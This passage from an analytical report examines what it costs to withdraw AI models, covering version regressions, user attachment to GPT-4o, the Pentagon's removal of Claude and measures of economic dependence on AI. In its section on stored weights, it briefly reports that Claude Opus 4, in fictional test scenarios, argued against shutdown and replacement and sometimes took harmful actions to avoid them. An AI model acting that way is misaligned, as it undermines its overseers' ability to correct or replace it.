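Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured what such a check could find. They took 900 questions from three public tests, covering graduate-level knowledge, olympiad mathematics and exact instruction-following. They asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each question 50 times, changing only the model name. The repetition was necessary because these models can answer the same question differently each time, so one wrong answer proves little.

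They counted a question as reliably worse if the share of correct answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was too large to be plausibly due to chance. To check the method, they randomly shuffled the labels showing which of the two models gave each answer, and reran the analysis 1,000 times. In at least 95% of these runs, the method found no reliable changes.

With the real labels, every comparison showed both gains and losses. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score rose on all three tests, but results got reliably worse on 5% to 8.3% of the questions. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the average fell on two of the tests, but results on some of their questions improved.

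On the 300 prompts of the instruction-following test, the average success rate rose by 1.9 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, with 34 prompts getting reliably better and 25 getting reliably worse. The sizes of the individual changes in this example are invented, but if success rose by 50 points on each of the 34, fell by 45 on each of the 25, and stayed the same on the rest, the gains would total 1,700 points and the losses 1,125. The net gain of 575 points, divided by 300 prompts, gives the 1.9-point average. A manager who saw only that average would approve the move, even though a customer whose software depended on one of the 25 prompts might see its success rate drop from 90% to 45%.

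Running each prompt once before and once after the switch is a weak safeguard. In Xu and Wu's simulation, this check caught 87 of the 202 reliable losses across all the comparisons. It also flagged 88 other prompts because their answers went from right to wrong in the single runs, but most of these prompts had not clearly changed.

Some losses depend on how strict the user is about format. On the instruction-following test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but only 0.04 points below when the marker ignored small differences in format. A program that expects an exact layout could fail because of a difference that a person reading the answer might not notice.

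These percentages would probably be lower in ordinary use. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, and several better-known tests had too few such questions to qualify. They also kept the prompts unchanged, whereas a developer can rewrite a prompt that stops working. The study covers only one company's models, but it gives good reason to think that a successor can leave some users with a lasting loss, L, while the published scores go up. A company that uses the model can estimate its own L by saving a few hundred typical requests and running each one many times on both models before the old one is retired.

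### Attachment to GPT-4o

People can also lose something they valued in a model even if its successor does every task better. Complaints about such a loss led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o within days of removing it from ChatGPT in August 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes a people-pleasing model to which some users had become attached. A model's tendency to please people may therefore make it harder to withdraw. The same trait had led OpenAI to roll back a GPT-4o update a few months before the August removal.

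Before removing GPT-4o a second time, OpenAI responded to the complaints by changing the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and letting users choose a warmer or friendlier style. It gave 15 days' notice on 29 January 2026, and this time it kept to the date. Business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o inside their custom assistants until 3 April.

OpenAI reported by then that only 0.1% of users used the model each day, but this doesn't necessarily mean the attachment had faded. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers, so if the percentage covers everyone who uses ChatGPT, most of them could not have chosen it. A tiny percentage can also be a lot of people, since 0.1% of 100 million is 100,000, and usage figures don't measure how much each person minded the withdrawal. Six months of overlap and successors that copied some of what people liked probably made the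 withdrawal easier, but outsiders can't tell how many users had adjusted and how many had just left.

The withdrawal cost should include attachment as part of L, though nobody has a good way to measure it. The August episode shows at least that a vocal minority of customers can get a withdrawal reversed within days when the provider has no strong reason to maintain it.

### Stored weights and the way back

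If a provider deletes a model's weights, it can't restore that model, and retraining from scratch would produce a different one. Anthropic promised in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists.

Storing a model's weights costs little compared with running the model, because the weights are a set of files, while a model offered to the public needs computers ready to answer requests. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to the number it serves, which is why it retires old ones. Its reasons for preserving retired models' weights include the interests of users and researchers and, more speculatively, the welfare of the models. Another reason is safety, because in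 fictional test scenarios Claude Opus 4 argued against being shut down and replaced, and sometimes took harmful actions to avoid it when the scenario left no other option. Anthropic hopes that models will react less badly to retirement if it doesn't mean deletion.

Anthropic went further for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to paying users of its chat product and, on request, to API customers. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that many users and researchers found the model especially compelling. Anthropic has not committed to doing the same for other models. It is therefore technically possible to return to any older Claude model whose weights Anthropic holds, but customers can count on having that option for hardly any of them.

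Even if a provider brings a model back, its customers have to adapt their software, which has changed in the meantime. Anthropic's newest API version, for instance, no longer accepts temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. An application that dropped this setting during a migration might need both the setting and an older API version to behave as it did before. Developers rarely practise moving back to an older model, and Kim's method deliberately excluded such changes.

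Retirement data are strong evidence about one kind of withdrawal, in which software moves to a successor model. About 70% of the projects in Kim's data that said what they moved to stayed with the same provider, and most of these switched to the replacement that the provider recommended.

OpenAI has retired at least one set of models without a successor. It was due to shut down its Sora 2 video models and their API on 24 September 2026, after six months' notice. OpenAI lists no replacement for them, though it recommends one for almost every other model it has retired. Customers had to find another company's video model or stop generating video. A study of what they did would reveal more about going without a model than studies of migrations from one GPT version to the next.

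## How the Pentagon replaced Claude

When a company withdraws a model version, most software that used it moves to the same company's next one. The US Department of Defense instead had to switch to other companies' models, and press reports describe the switch in enough detail to show what this involves.

Anthropic announced a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Air Force Times, Claude was the first AI model approved to run on classified military networks, and staff took it up quickly. They used it to search large datasets and write code. Claude also ran inside the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that supplies intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. US forces were using it in the war with Iran.

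The department's leaders began to worry about this reliance in January 2026, after the US raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Ma (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* that Anthropic asked Palantir whether its AI had been used in the raid. Anthropic called the question routine. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, thought the model might fail or refuse a task in the next operation, and warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. They had not reached a compromise by late February.

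### From order to removal

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered the U.S. government to stop using Anthropic, and Hegseth promised a seamless transition during the six-month phase-out (Ma, 2026, *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*). Hegseth also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps contractors from using a company's products in military work.

Reports give different dates for that designation. Hegseth announced it online on 27 February, Air Force Times gives 3 March, and Toropin (2026) quotes a 5 March statement in which the Pentagon said it had officially informed the company. 27 February is the best starting point for measuring delay, because everyone affected knew from then on that Claude had to be removed.

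| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump gives the order; six months run out on 27 August |
| 6 March | A Pentagon memo allows 180 days, until 2 September |
| 2 April | A second memo restarts the 180 days, until 29 September |
| Late April | Google's Gemini is in use on classified projects |
| 21 May | The Air Force issues its own removal order |
| 10 September | Michael says about 90% of the classified work has moved |
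| 5 October | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's products |

Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* uses internal memos to trace how the deadline changed. The April memo repeated the March one almost word for word but no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, relays the BBC's report and attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

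Accounts conflict on when Maven stopped using Claude. Michael told reporters on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In the BBC story that Prensa Libre published in October, sources said Claude had still been in Maven shortly before. The Star reported on 25 May that the military relied heavily on Claude for Maven (*Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic*, 2026), so the move can't have finished much more than three months before Michael spoke. Michael and the BBC's sources could both be right if the main service had switched while some older workflows still called Claude. A log showing the last request to Claude would settle the question far more reliably than an official announcement.

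### What the Pentagon had to change

Replacing Claude was easier than finding every place that used it, which staff and contractors had to do first. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir says that swapping one model for another is simple, and the magazine estimates that it takes minutes. Software companies build on each other's products, so a contractor may not know that an application it bought depends on Anthropic. The Air Force Research Laboratory gave its contractors until 1 August to report every use and until 1 September to remove them all.

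Prompts and workflows needed more work. Maven used many that Palantir's side had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and a source told Air Force Times that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. In early March, the Pentagon began testing rival models with 25 heavy AI users from five regional commands. These users found that the models answered the same prompts differently, and that adjusting the prompts for each model gave better results. Moving a prompt to another model therefore means rewriting and testing it, even if that model is just as good. The official who described the tests gave no scores, so it's unclear how much rewriting the prompts needed.

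Developers had also built agents to sift through large amounts of data, and expected to lose them in the move. There may not have been many such agents on the classified networks. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that Claude worked there more like a chatbot than an autonomous agent. She said it ran on top of existing software and was not connected to weapons. An organisation whose agents carry out long tasks on their own would probably have more to rebuild.

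Any replacement then had to pass a security review before the Pentagon could use it on a classified system. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. This part of the switching time depends on how quickly reviewers work, so hiring more programmers does little to shorten it.

Users also had to retrain, mostly by trial and error. People who have worked with a model for months know which of its answers to check. Kahn worried that users would keep looking for Claude's typical mistakes and miss the different ones the new model made. A budget for training courses would not include the cost of those missed errors.

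### Waiting for a reversal

Some staff delayed because they expected the dispute to end. The chief information officer of one federal agency told Air Force Times that they planned to go slowly, betting on a deal before the six months were up. Contractors wondered whether to commit to a rival or remove Claude in a way that let them bring it back quickly. They had some reason to wait. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Michael had emailed Anthropic on 4 March, five days after Hegseth's announcement, saying the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on wording.

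A simple calculation shows when waiting pays. Let S be the switching cost, K the extra cost of a rushed move or a missed deadline, and p the probability that the order is reversed in time. Moving now costs S. Waiting costs nothing if the reversal comes and S + K if it doesn't, so its expected cost is (1 − p)(S + K). This is less than S whenever

p > K / (S + K)

In a hypothetical case where moving now costs $1 million and rushing later would add $300,000, waiting is cheaper once the chance of a reversal exceeds 23%. A customer with a large switching cost may therefore delay even when it thinks a reversal is unlikely. Waiting can also increase the switching cost. One Pentagon technologist said some staff were slow to replace Claude because they were still using it to create new workflows.

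For individuals, K could include their jobs. One official said that staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". Companies with military contracts also had a strong reason to move early. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that within days, ten companies in one investor's portfolio had backed off using Claude for defence work and were looking for a replacement.

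Two court rulings changed the odds that the ban would be reversed, but neither can have made much difference to the total time, because most of the work had already moved by the first. On 27 August, the day of the original deadline, Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Contractors could now hope that the ban would not last. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported that a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist a week later. A federal appeals court upheld it on 25 September, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Federal Times, 2026), which left contractors little reason to hold out for the four days until the final deadline.

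### Forecasts and the outcome

In March Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon reported completing the whole removal in a little over seven. Officials had made more optimistic forecasts than Saunders, including Hegseth's promise. Michael expected minimal disruption because the department was already adopting other models, according to MeriTalk. But the officials underestimated the disruption. By May, Michael was explaining that "it wasn't like I could just turn on a few other models that easily", in remarks quoted by Defense One (2026).

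Several things probably made the change faster than Saunders expected. OpenAI agreed on the evening of the order to put its models on the classified network, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). Heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready* reported that government agencies could get OpenAI's services through Amazon's cloud by mid-March. This may have saved some of the work of setting up a new supplier. The department's leaders also treated the move as urgent and made contractors report their progress.

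Saunders may have been thinking of certifying a whole new system, which could need much more review than adding a new model to a platform that already has approval. It isn't publicly known whether reviewers worked faster, reused earlier approvals or put off some of the checks. If they put off checks, flaws that a full review would have found may still turn up.

The Pentagon could also keep using Claude while replacing it. Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost, with help from its engineers, and the military went on using Claude in the war with Iran. This overlap probably spared the Pentagon most of the daily losses. Fable 5's users had no overlap in June, when the model became unavailable in a single evening.

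Some losses occurred anyway. One official told Air Force Times that staff who had used Claude to query large datasets had in some cases gone back to doing it by hand in Microsoft Excel. Developers lost Claude Code, which many had used. These reports don't include hours or amounts, so they can't be used to calculate lost output.

One comparison that does have numbers is misleading, because it mostly reflects features missing from a government portal rather than how Claude compares with its replacements. In September an official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with a private Claude subscription at home as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed the department's general AI portal, GenAI.mil, which doesn't let users build agents or connect the model to their email. The portal serves unclassified work and already had Gemini when ChatGPT and Grok were added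 on 31 August, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

The Pentagon may lose little in the long run by replacing Claude. Michael said Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. The Star's source also said the test users had objected less than expected to trying other models. But Michael was defending the policy, and in March a contractor had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. AI models in general also improved during those seven months, so users could prefer the new ones and still be worse off than with an up-to-date Claude.

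### How much the case proves

The case can support optimism about withdrawal. A large bureaucracy took about seven months, in the middle of a war, to remove a model that Michael called "deeply embedded". It did so even though many of its staff thought Claude was the best tool available and security rules slowed every change.

The case can also support a much gloomier view. The Pentagon replaced Claude with rival models that do similar work, so it never had to manage without advanced AI. The order came from the president, who could press staff and suppliers harder than almost any other customer, and the department still missed its first deadline. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that parts of the National Security Agency, which belongs to the department, lost access to Mythos 5 only in June. Anthropic released that model on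 9 June, so some agency staff had apparently started using a new Anthropic model more than three months after the order to remove the old ones.

The more pessimistic view is more accurate about whether society could withdraw a dangerous kind of AI, though the case is fairly encouraging for a dispute with one provider. An ordinary company would have less power to force the change through but would also face lighter security reviews, so its switch could take more or less than seven months.

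### Indicators for a change of provider

The number of alternatives on the day of the order is a useful warning sign if it counts only models already running on the same network. A customer can check its own number at any time. By Michael's account, the Pentagon depended on a single vendor for classified work, so its number was zero. Counting signed agreements would have overstated its readiness, because OpenAI signed that evening. The first public confirmation of a rival in classified use came about two months later, when the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that Gemini was running on classified projects, according to Briefs' *The Pentagon Is Going Bigger On Google's AI After Cutting Anthropic* (2026). By May the department had deals with eight AI developers.

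The share of work moved per month shows whether a deadline is realistic. Moving 90% between 27 February and 10 September averages about 14 percentage points a month, though the pace was probably uneven. On 17 March, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported Stanley's estimate that the department would need more than a month to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in Iran. If nothing moved before mid-April, the rate after that was about 19 points a month.

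Michael's percentages are too vague to support anything more precise. In late August he said that the department had deleted over 90% of the software, according to Harici's *Pentagon to fully purge Anthropic AI from systems by end of September*. About two weeks later his figure was "about 90%". The earlier figure covered all the department's systems and the later one only classified work, so they may not be comparable. Neither has a stated unit. A count of systems would give a rarely used summarising tool the same weight as Maven, whereas a count of requests still going to Claude would show how much work was left.

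Slippage is the delay divided by the time originally allowed. The deadline moved by 33 days, from 27 August to 29 September, which is 18% of the original 181 days. If the Pentagon stopped using Claude only on 5 October, the day of the BBC's report, slippage was 22%. These figures depend heavily on the starting date. Measured against the deadline in the April memo, the Pentagon was at most six days late.

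Passing the order down took much of the time. The Air Force issued its own order 83 days after Trump's, and its research laboratory sent contractors a formal notice on 9 July, 132 days after Trump's order. Contractors who had received no earlier official notice had 54 days to find Claude in their systems, remove it and replace it.

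## How much economic activity depends on AI

The Pentagon is one customer, so its experience can't show how much a whole economy would lose if it had to give up a model. Only dependence, which is how much output falls when AI is no longer available, directly measures how hard a withdrawal would be. Most published figures on AI in the economy instead measure adoption, the share of people or businesses that use AI at all, or intensity, how much of their work uses it. These figures are much easier to collect, and they help show where large losses are possible.

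### How many businesses and workers use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In the latest results, 25.0% said they had and 28.2% expected to within six months, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In early May, the share using AI was 19.8%, according to *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026). The 25.0% and 19.8% figures both come from a question about AI "in any business function", which the bureau introduced in November 2025. The earlier question covered only the production of goods or services, so a chart that joins the two series exaggerates the growth.

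The polling company Gallup asks employees instead. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, as of August, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% every day. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), from the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 89% of survey respondents worked for organisations that regularly use AI in at least one business function.

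These figures can all be right because they measure different things. For example, an economy might have nine firms with 10 employees each and one firm with 910. If only the large firm uses AI, and 300 of its staff work with it, then 10% of firms use AI, 30% of workers use it, and 91% of workers have an employer that uses it.

Employment in the real US economy is also concentrated in large firms. Those with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms but employ 56% of workers, according to Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note from the Federal Reserve. Allen compared the Census figures with a survey of individuals and a survey of business executives. The table adds a version of the Census figure that weights each firm by its number of employees. All the figures date from around the end of 2025.

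| What the survey counts | Who answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | Businesses | 18% |
| Firms that use AI, weighted by employees | Businesses | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI at work | Individuals | 41% |
| Firms that use language models, weighted by employees | Executives | 54% |
| Firms that use any AI, weighted by employees | Executives | 78% |

Allen thinks the spread is probably due mainly to differences in sampling and in the unit counted. But weighting raises the Census figure only from 18% to 32% (*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 2026), still 46 points below the executives' 78%, which suggests that firm size explains only part of the spread. Allen offers other explanations: businesses answering the Census may think only of substantial uses, about a tenth of them say they don't know, and senior executives may feel pressure to report that their company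 uses AI.

Each survey also has its own weakness. McKinsey's 1,719 respondents came from 97 countries, and 36% of them worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, so the result is a poor guide to the typical business. The Census Bureau surveys a much broader range of firms, but only about 10% responded in the period that Bonney, Breaux and colleagues analysed, leaving about 117,000 businesses. Even a sample that large can give the wrong share of firms using AI if those firms are more or less willing than others to respond.

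Gallup's 16% is a better guide to the effects of a withdrawal than its 53%, because someone who uses AI a few times a year would hardly notice its absence. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the businesses using AI did so in three or fewer functions. Sales and marketing was the most common, at 52%, while production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common. Losing AI at the start of 2026 would therefore have affected marketing at more businesses than production.

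Profit is a poor measure of how much firms depend on AI. Only 37% of McKinsey's respondents attributed any of their organisation's profit to AI, a share that had barely changed in a year, but the others could not necessarily drop AI without a loss. Dependence is how much worse a firm would do without the model, which can differ from how much the firm has gained since adopting it. A firm that has dismantled its old way of working could lose heavily without AI even if AI never raised its profit.

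### How much work passes through AI

One of the most detailed public sources on intensity is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Anthropic samples conversations and has Claude label them, so that its researchers can describe usage without reading individual transcripts. Claude matches each conversation to a task in O*NET, a US government catalogue of what people do in each occupation. It also sorts the conversation into one of five types of interaction, which Anthropic groups into two categories:

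- Automation covers conversations in which the user hands over a task with little further input. The user may give a single instruction, such as to translate a document, or a short series of corrections.
- Augmentation covers conversations in which the user stays involved, by developing a piece of work together with Claude, asking it to explain something or having it check work the user has done.

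Augmentation made up 53% of conversations on Claude.ai, the chat product, in February 2026 and 52% in November 2025, according to PPC Land. Companies delegate more when their own software calls the model. In September 2025, Anthropic classed 77% of business API use as automation, compared with about 50% of use on Claude.ai.

The API figure has since become hard to interpret. Anthropic (2026) reported that automation had fallen sharply in its February API data, but this probably reflects a change in the sample. Claude Code had grown to make up a large share of it. Claude Code splits a programming job into many small calls, and the index labels each one as a separate task. Delegating an entire program could therefore appear in the data as a long series of small exchanges. PPC Land also attributes the fall to how the index classifies workflows.

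Other figures in the February data suggest that delegation is increasing. Automated sales outreach and automated trading at least doubled their shares of API use in three months. The ten most common tasks made up 33% of API traffic, up from 28% the previous August, which suggests that a withdrawal would heavily affect a few kinds of work.

The index also rates how much Claude decides for itself, from 1 to 5, which measures delegation more directly. In June, Anthropic (2026) reported that sessions in Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than conversations in the chat product and Cowork, its tool for longer office tasks. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating the same kinds of work more fully. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds in chat or Cowork, but one human prompt in Claude Code. As of mid-November, Anthropic had not updated the index's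 public dashboard since 26 June, so its figures predate the company's newest models.

According to Anthropic's index, 49% of jobs have had at least a quarter of their tasks done with Claude. A task counts once it has appeared in the data, even if hardly anyone in that job uses Claude for it, so the figure doesn't mean that a quarter of the work in those jobs goes through the model. Shares of conversations also don't measure total use, since they could stay the same if every customer doubled its use.

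Relying on one provider's data makes this worse. Computing tasks account for about a third of conversations on Claude.ai, but computing jobs are 4% of US employment. The API data leave out customers who reach Claude through cloud resellers. Claude also assigns the labels, so a consistent mistake could look like a trend. Most importantly, the index doesn't cover what customers would do without Claude.

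Even accurate usage data can overstate how much output depends on AI. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* used data from more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub to follow successive generations of AI coding tools. By the time programmers were using autonomous agents, code changes had risen by 180%, but the number of projects had risen by only 50%. If removing the tools undid these gains, code changes would fall by 64% (from 280 to 100) and projects by 33% (from 150 to 100). The estimated loss would be almost twice as high if it were based on code changes instead of projects.

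Time saved is also a poor measure of how much output would be at risk if AI were withdrawn. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) asked workers how much time AI saved them on particular tasks and how much their output had changed. The correlation between the two was 0.008, practically zero. Both answers were the workers' own estimates, so errors in them may have hidden a real link.

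### Two firms with the same usage

Dependence has a simple definition. If Y is a firm's normal daily output and Yₜ is its output on day t after losing the model, then

Dₜ = (Y − Yₜ) / Y

Dₜ is 0 if the firm loses no output that day and 1 if it produces nothing. Multiplying Dₜ by the value of a normal day's output gives that day's loss, d, in the withdrawal cost W.

Suppose a recruitment agency and an online travel agency each send 10,000 requests a day to the same model, and each produces work worth $100,000 a day. The recruiters use the model to tidy up letters, and without it they get 5% less done. The travel agency uses the model to read customers' messages and make the bookings, and its few remaining staff could handle only 20% of this work. On the first day without the model, the recruiters lose $5,000 of output and the travel agency loses $80,000.

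If the model is permanently withdrawn, the recruiters might take 20 working days to return to full output, at a total cost of $100,000. The travel agency might spend $100,000 on connecting a rival's model, which would take ten working days and fully restore its output. It would lose $800,000 in the meantime, so its W is $900,000, nine times the recruiters'. A survey would still count both firms as adopters, and both would log the same number of requests.

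An index that separates delegation from assistance would at least flag the travel agency, but it could also be misleading. If the agency had already connected and tested a rival model, it might be down for one hour of an eight-hour day and lose $10,000. The agency would then have a lower withdrawal cost than the recruiters, even though it had automated far more of its work.

### Outages and bans as experiments

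Few firms will switch off a useful model to see what happens, so researchers study outages and bans instead. These can serve as natural experiments if their timing is unrelated to how much work people had that day. Researchers can then compare output while the model is unavailable with output at similar times when it was available, or with the output of people who kept their access.

Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT was one of the first such experiments. The country's data protection authority blocked the chatbot over privacy concerns from 1 April until late that month. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Kreitmeir and Raschky pointed out that ChatGPT was so new that its absence might make no systematic difference. Their later results for Italian programmers on GitHub fit that expectation, showing no significant overall change.

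Some differences are not visible in the overall figure. According to *Beyond Code*, less experienced programmers produced more and better work during the ban, which Kreitmeir and Raschky took as a sign that ChatGPT had been holding them back. Programmers marked noticeably fewer bug reports and requests as resolved.

Programmers could still use AI during Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT. Some got around the block, and *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) explains that the others still had GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard. Some programmers complained online that ChatGPT had become essential to their daily routine. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because programmers in 2023 used a chatbot to help with pieces of code, whereas many now hand whole tasks to agents.

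More recent studies examine how outages affect the stock market, where researchers can observe activity minute by minute. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that trading volume fell significantly while ChatGPT was down. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025) adds that the drop was larger for companies with fresh news and for those with more of their shares held by institutions that buy and sell quickly, as one would expect if investors were using ChatGPT to interpret the news.

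*GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) measures how AI outages affect trading by small investors. It compares their trades in each stock during five-minute periods of an outage with those at the same times on other days, allowing for differences between companies and for recent price movements. During outages, the number of trades fell by 6.3% and the volume by 5.6%. The effect remained on days without company news or major economic announcements, and a placebo test found no significant effect.

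The 6.3% drop is a fall of 4.1 trades from an average of 65.2, and the reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 11%. This is good evidence of some reliance on ChatGPT, but the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The figure is an average over all small investors, most of whom may not have been using ChatGPT. If ChatGPT users normally made a fifth of the trades, they must have cut their own trading by nearly a third to cause this drop.

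These missing trades are hard to count as lost output, because an investor who waits an hour to buy a share may lose nothing, and some trades are better not made. The studies show that an outage changes what people do, but not how much that change is worth. For most other kinds of work, researchers can't count output every five minutes, as they can with trades.

Outages are also not entirely random. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* found that disruptions to Claude in early 2026 clustered around demand surges and new model releases. If a service tends to fail when people are busiest, comparing an outage with an ordinary hour mixes the effect of losing the model with the effect of a busy day. The exclusion of news days in He's study deals with part of this problem for the stock market.

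Public complaints are an even less reliable measure, because their number also depends on how often the service fails. Users filed 314,996 reports of problems with Claude on Downdetector, a website that tracks outages, in the first quarter of 2026. But the typical daily number of reports about ChatGPT nearly halved between April 2025 and April 2026, according to ICT Business. ChatGPT was growing during that time, but it had also become more reliable. Complaints can also exaggerate the effect of losing access, as Italian programmers' complaints did in 2023 when compared with the data. NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"* quotes a start-up founder's estimate after an outage in February, but the founder offered no measurement to support it.

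### From a short outage to a long withdrawal

An outage study estimates D for the first few hours, but W depends on D over weeks or months, so the early value can be too low or too high.

Dₜ is an underestimate when backlogs build up. Suppose an office receives 100 cases in an eight-hour day and can handle only 80 without AI. A two-hour outage leaves five cases unfinished, which the staff can clear the next morning. After 30 working days without AI, 600 cases are waiting, or seven and a half days' work at the slower rate, and customers may have started to leave. Dₜ is 20% in both cases, but only the longer outage does lasting damage.

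Outage studies also reflect a firm's current staff. A later outage will cost more if the people who knew how to do the work without AI have left. Such departures seem uncommon so far. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports AI-related job cuts at only 2% of firms in the Census survey. In McKinsey's survey, 14% of respondents at organisations using AI said it had contributed to a smaller workforce over the past year, and 39% expected this in the coming year. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, but Lichtenberg notes that such a count misses people who left without being replaced. Firms that shrink this way may not realise how much they depend on the model until it fails.

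On the other hand, people who expect a service to return within the hour have little reason to find an alternative. They take a break or do something else, so their output can fall much further in that hour than it would a few weeks into a permanent withdrawal. By then, most would have switched to another model, brought back an old procedure or dropped the tasks that weren't worth doing by hand. An outage can also make postponed work look lost. Researchers can check for this by measuring whether output rises above normal after the service returns.

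Outages usually affect one provider, so they are better evidence about losing a single company's models than about losing AI altogether. *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026) describes a paper by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic on outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers could use data on all three to see whether people switch to a rival when one service fails, and what happens in the rare hours when two fail together.

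Trials that give people AI don't measure what would happen if it were taken away. In one experiment that *When the Scaffold Stays On* cites, programmers with GitHub Copilot finished a task 55.8% faster than those without it. Taking Copilot away from experienced users may not have an equal and opposite effect. The call-centre workers who stayed faster during outages had kept some of the benefit, while a firm that had rebuilt its whole process around the tool could lose more than it had gained.

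A better test would be a planned pause, in which a company switches the model off for randomly chosen teams for two weeks and counts finished work, errors and backlog until work is back to normal. Two weeks is long enough for people to stop waiting for the model and start adapting. Workers could also keep a diary, as in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a study of knowledge workers going without language models, to record the workarounds that output counts miss.

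### Hospitals, power grids and other critical services

Figures for whole industries give only a rough idea of AI's role in critical services. In late 2025, 41% of health care employees told Gallup they used AI at work, compared with 77% in technology, according to The HR Digest. Daily use is much less common, ranging from 8% to 17% in August 2026 across the industries Gallup tracks outside technology, finance and professional services.

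In such figures, a hospital where doctors draft letters with a chatbot counts the same as one where AI helps decide which patient to see first. The figures also mix different technologies. The older Census question included machine learning and voice recognition among its examples of AI, so a hospital could count as a user because it had a specialised program for reading scans. Withdrawing Claude or ChatGPT would not affect that program unless it relied on one of them.

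Money is a bad unit for these services. A hospital that can handle 99% of its normal workload without AI has a D of only 1%, but if the remaining 1% is emergency care, some patients may die. Timing also matters. A letter can wait until Monday, but a power grid has to match supply to demand continuously and can't make up for a blackout by producing more electricity the next day.

It would be more useful to measure how long a service can run safely without its AI tools, and how much of its essential work the fallback can handle in that time. The Census, Gallup and McKinsey figures include neither. A hospital could pause one tool during a drill, with extra staff on duty, and time how long urgent scans wait for a reading. A grid operator could run its older forecasting method alongside the AI for a month and compare the errors without risking anyone's supply.

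Even a drill would miss dependence on AI for software it wrote earlier. In McKinsey's survey, 39% of health care respondents and 38% of those in energy and materials said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. Only 47 people answered for health care, so that share is very uncertain. Such software may keep running when the coding tool is withdrawn, so an outage study could find no dependence on the tool even if nobody on the staff could repair the software without it.

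## Whether people can still do the work without AI

When an organisation loses its AI model and no other model can take over, people have to do the work. Whether they can do it depends on how much of its capacity to work without AI the organisation has kept. That capacity declines when nobody maintains it, and the decline is easy to miss while the model is working.

| Part of the fallback | What runs it down | What rebuilding takes |
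|---|---|---|
| Trained staff | Layoffs, or leavers whom nobody replaces | Hiring and training, from weeks for a simple job to years for a specialist one |
| Practised skill | Staff stop doing the task themselves | Practice, probably less than a beginner needs |
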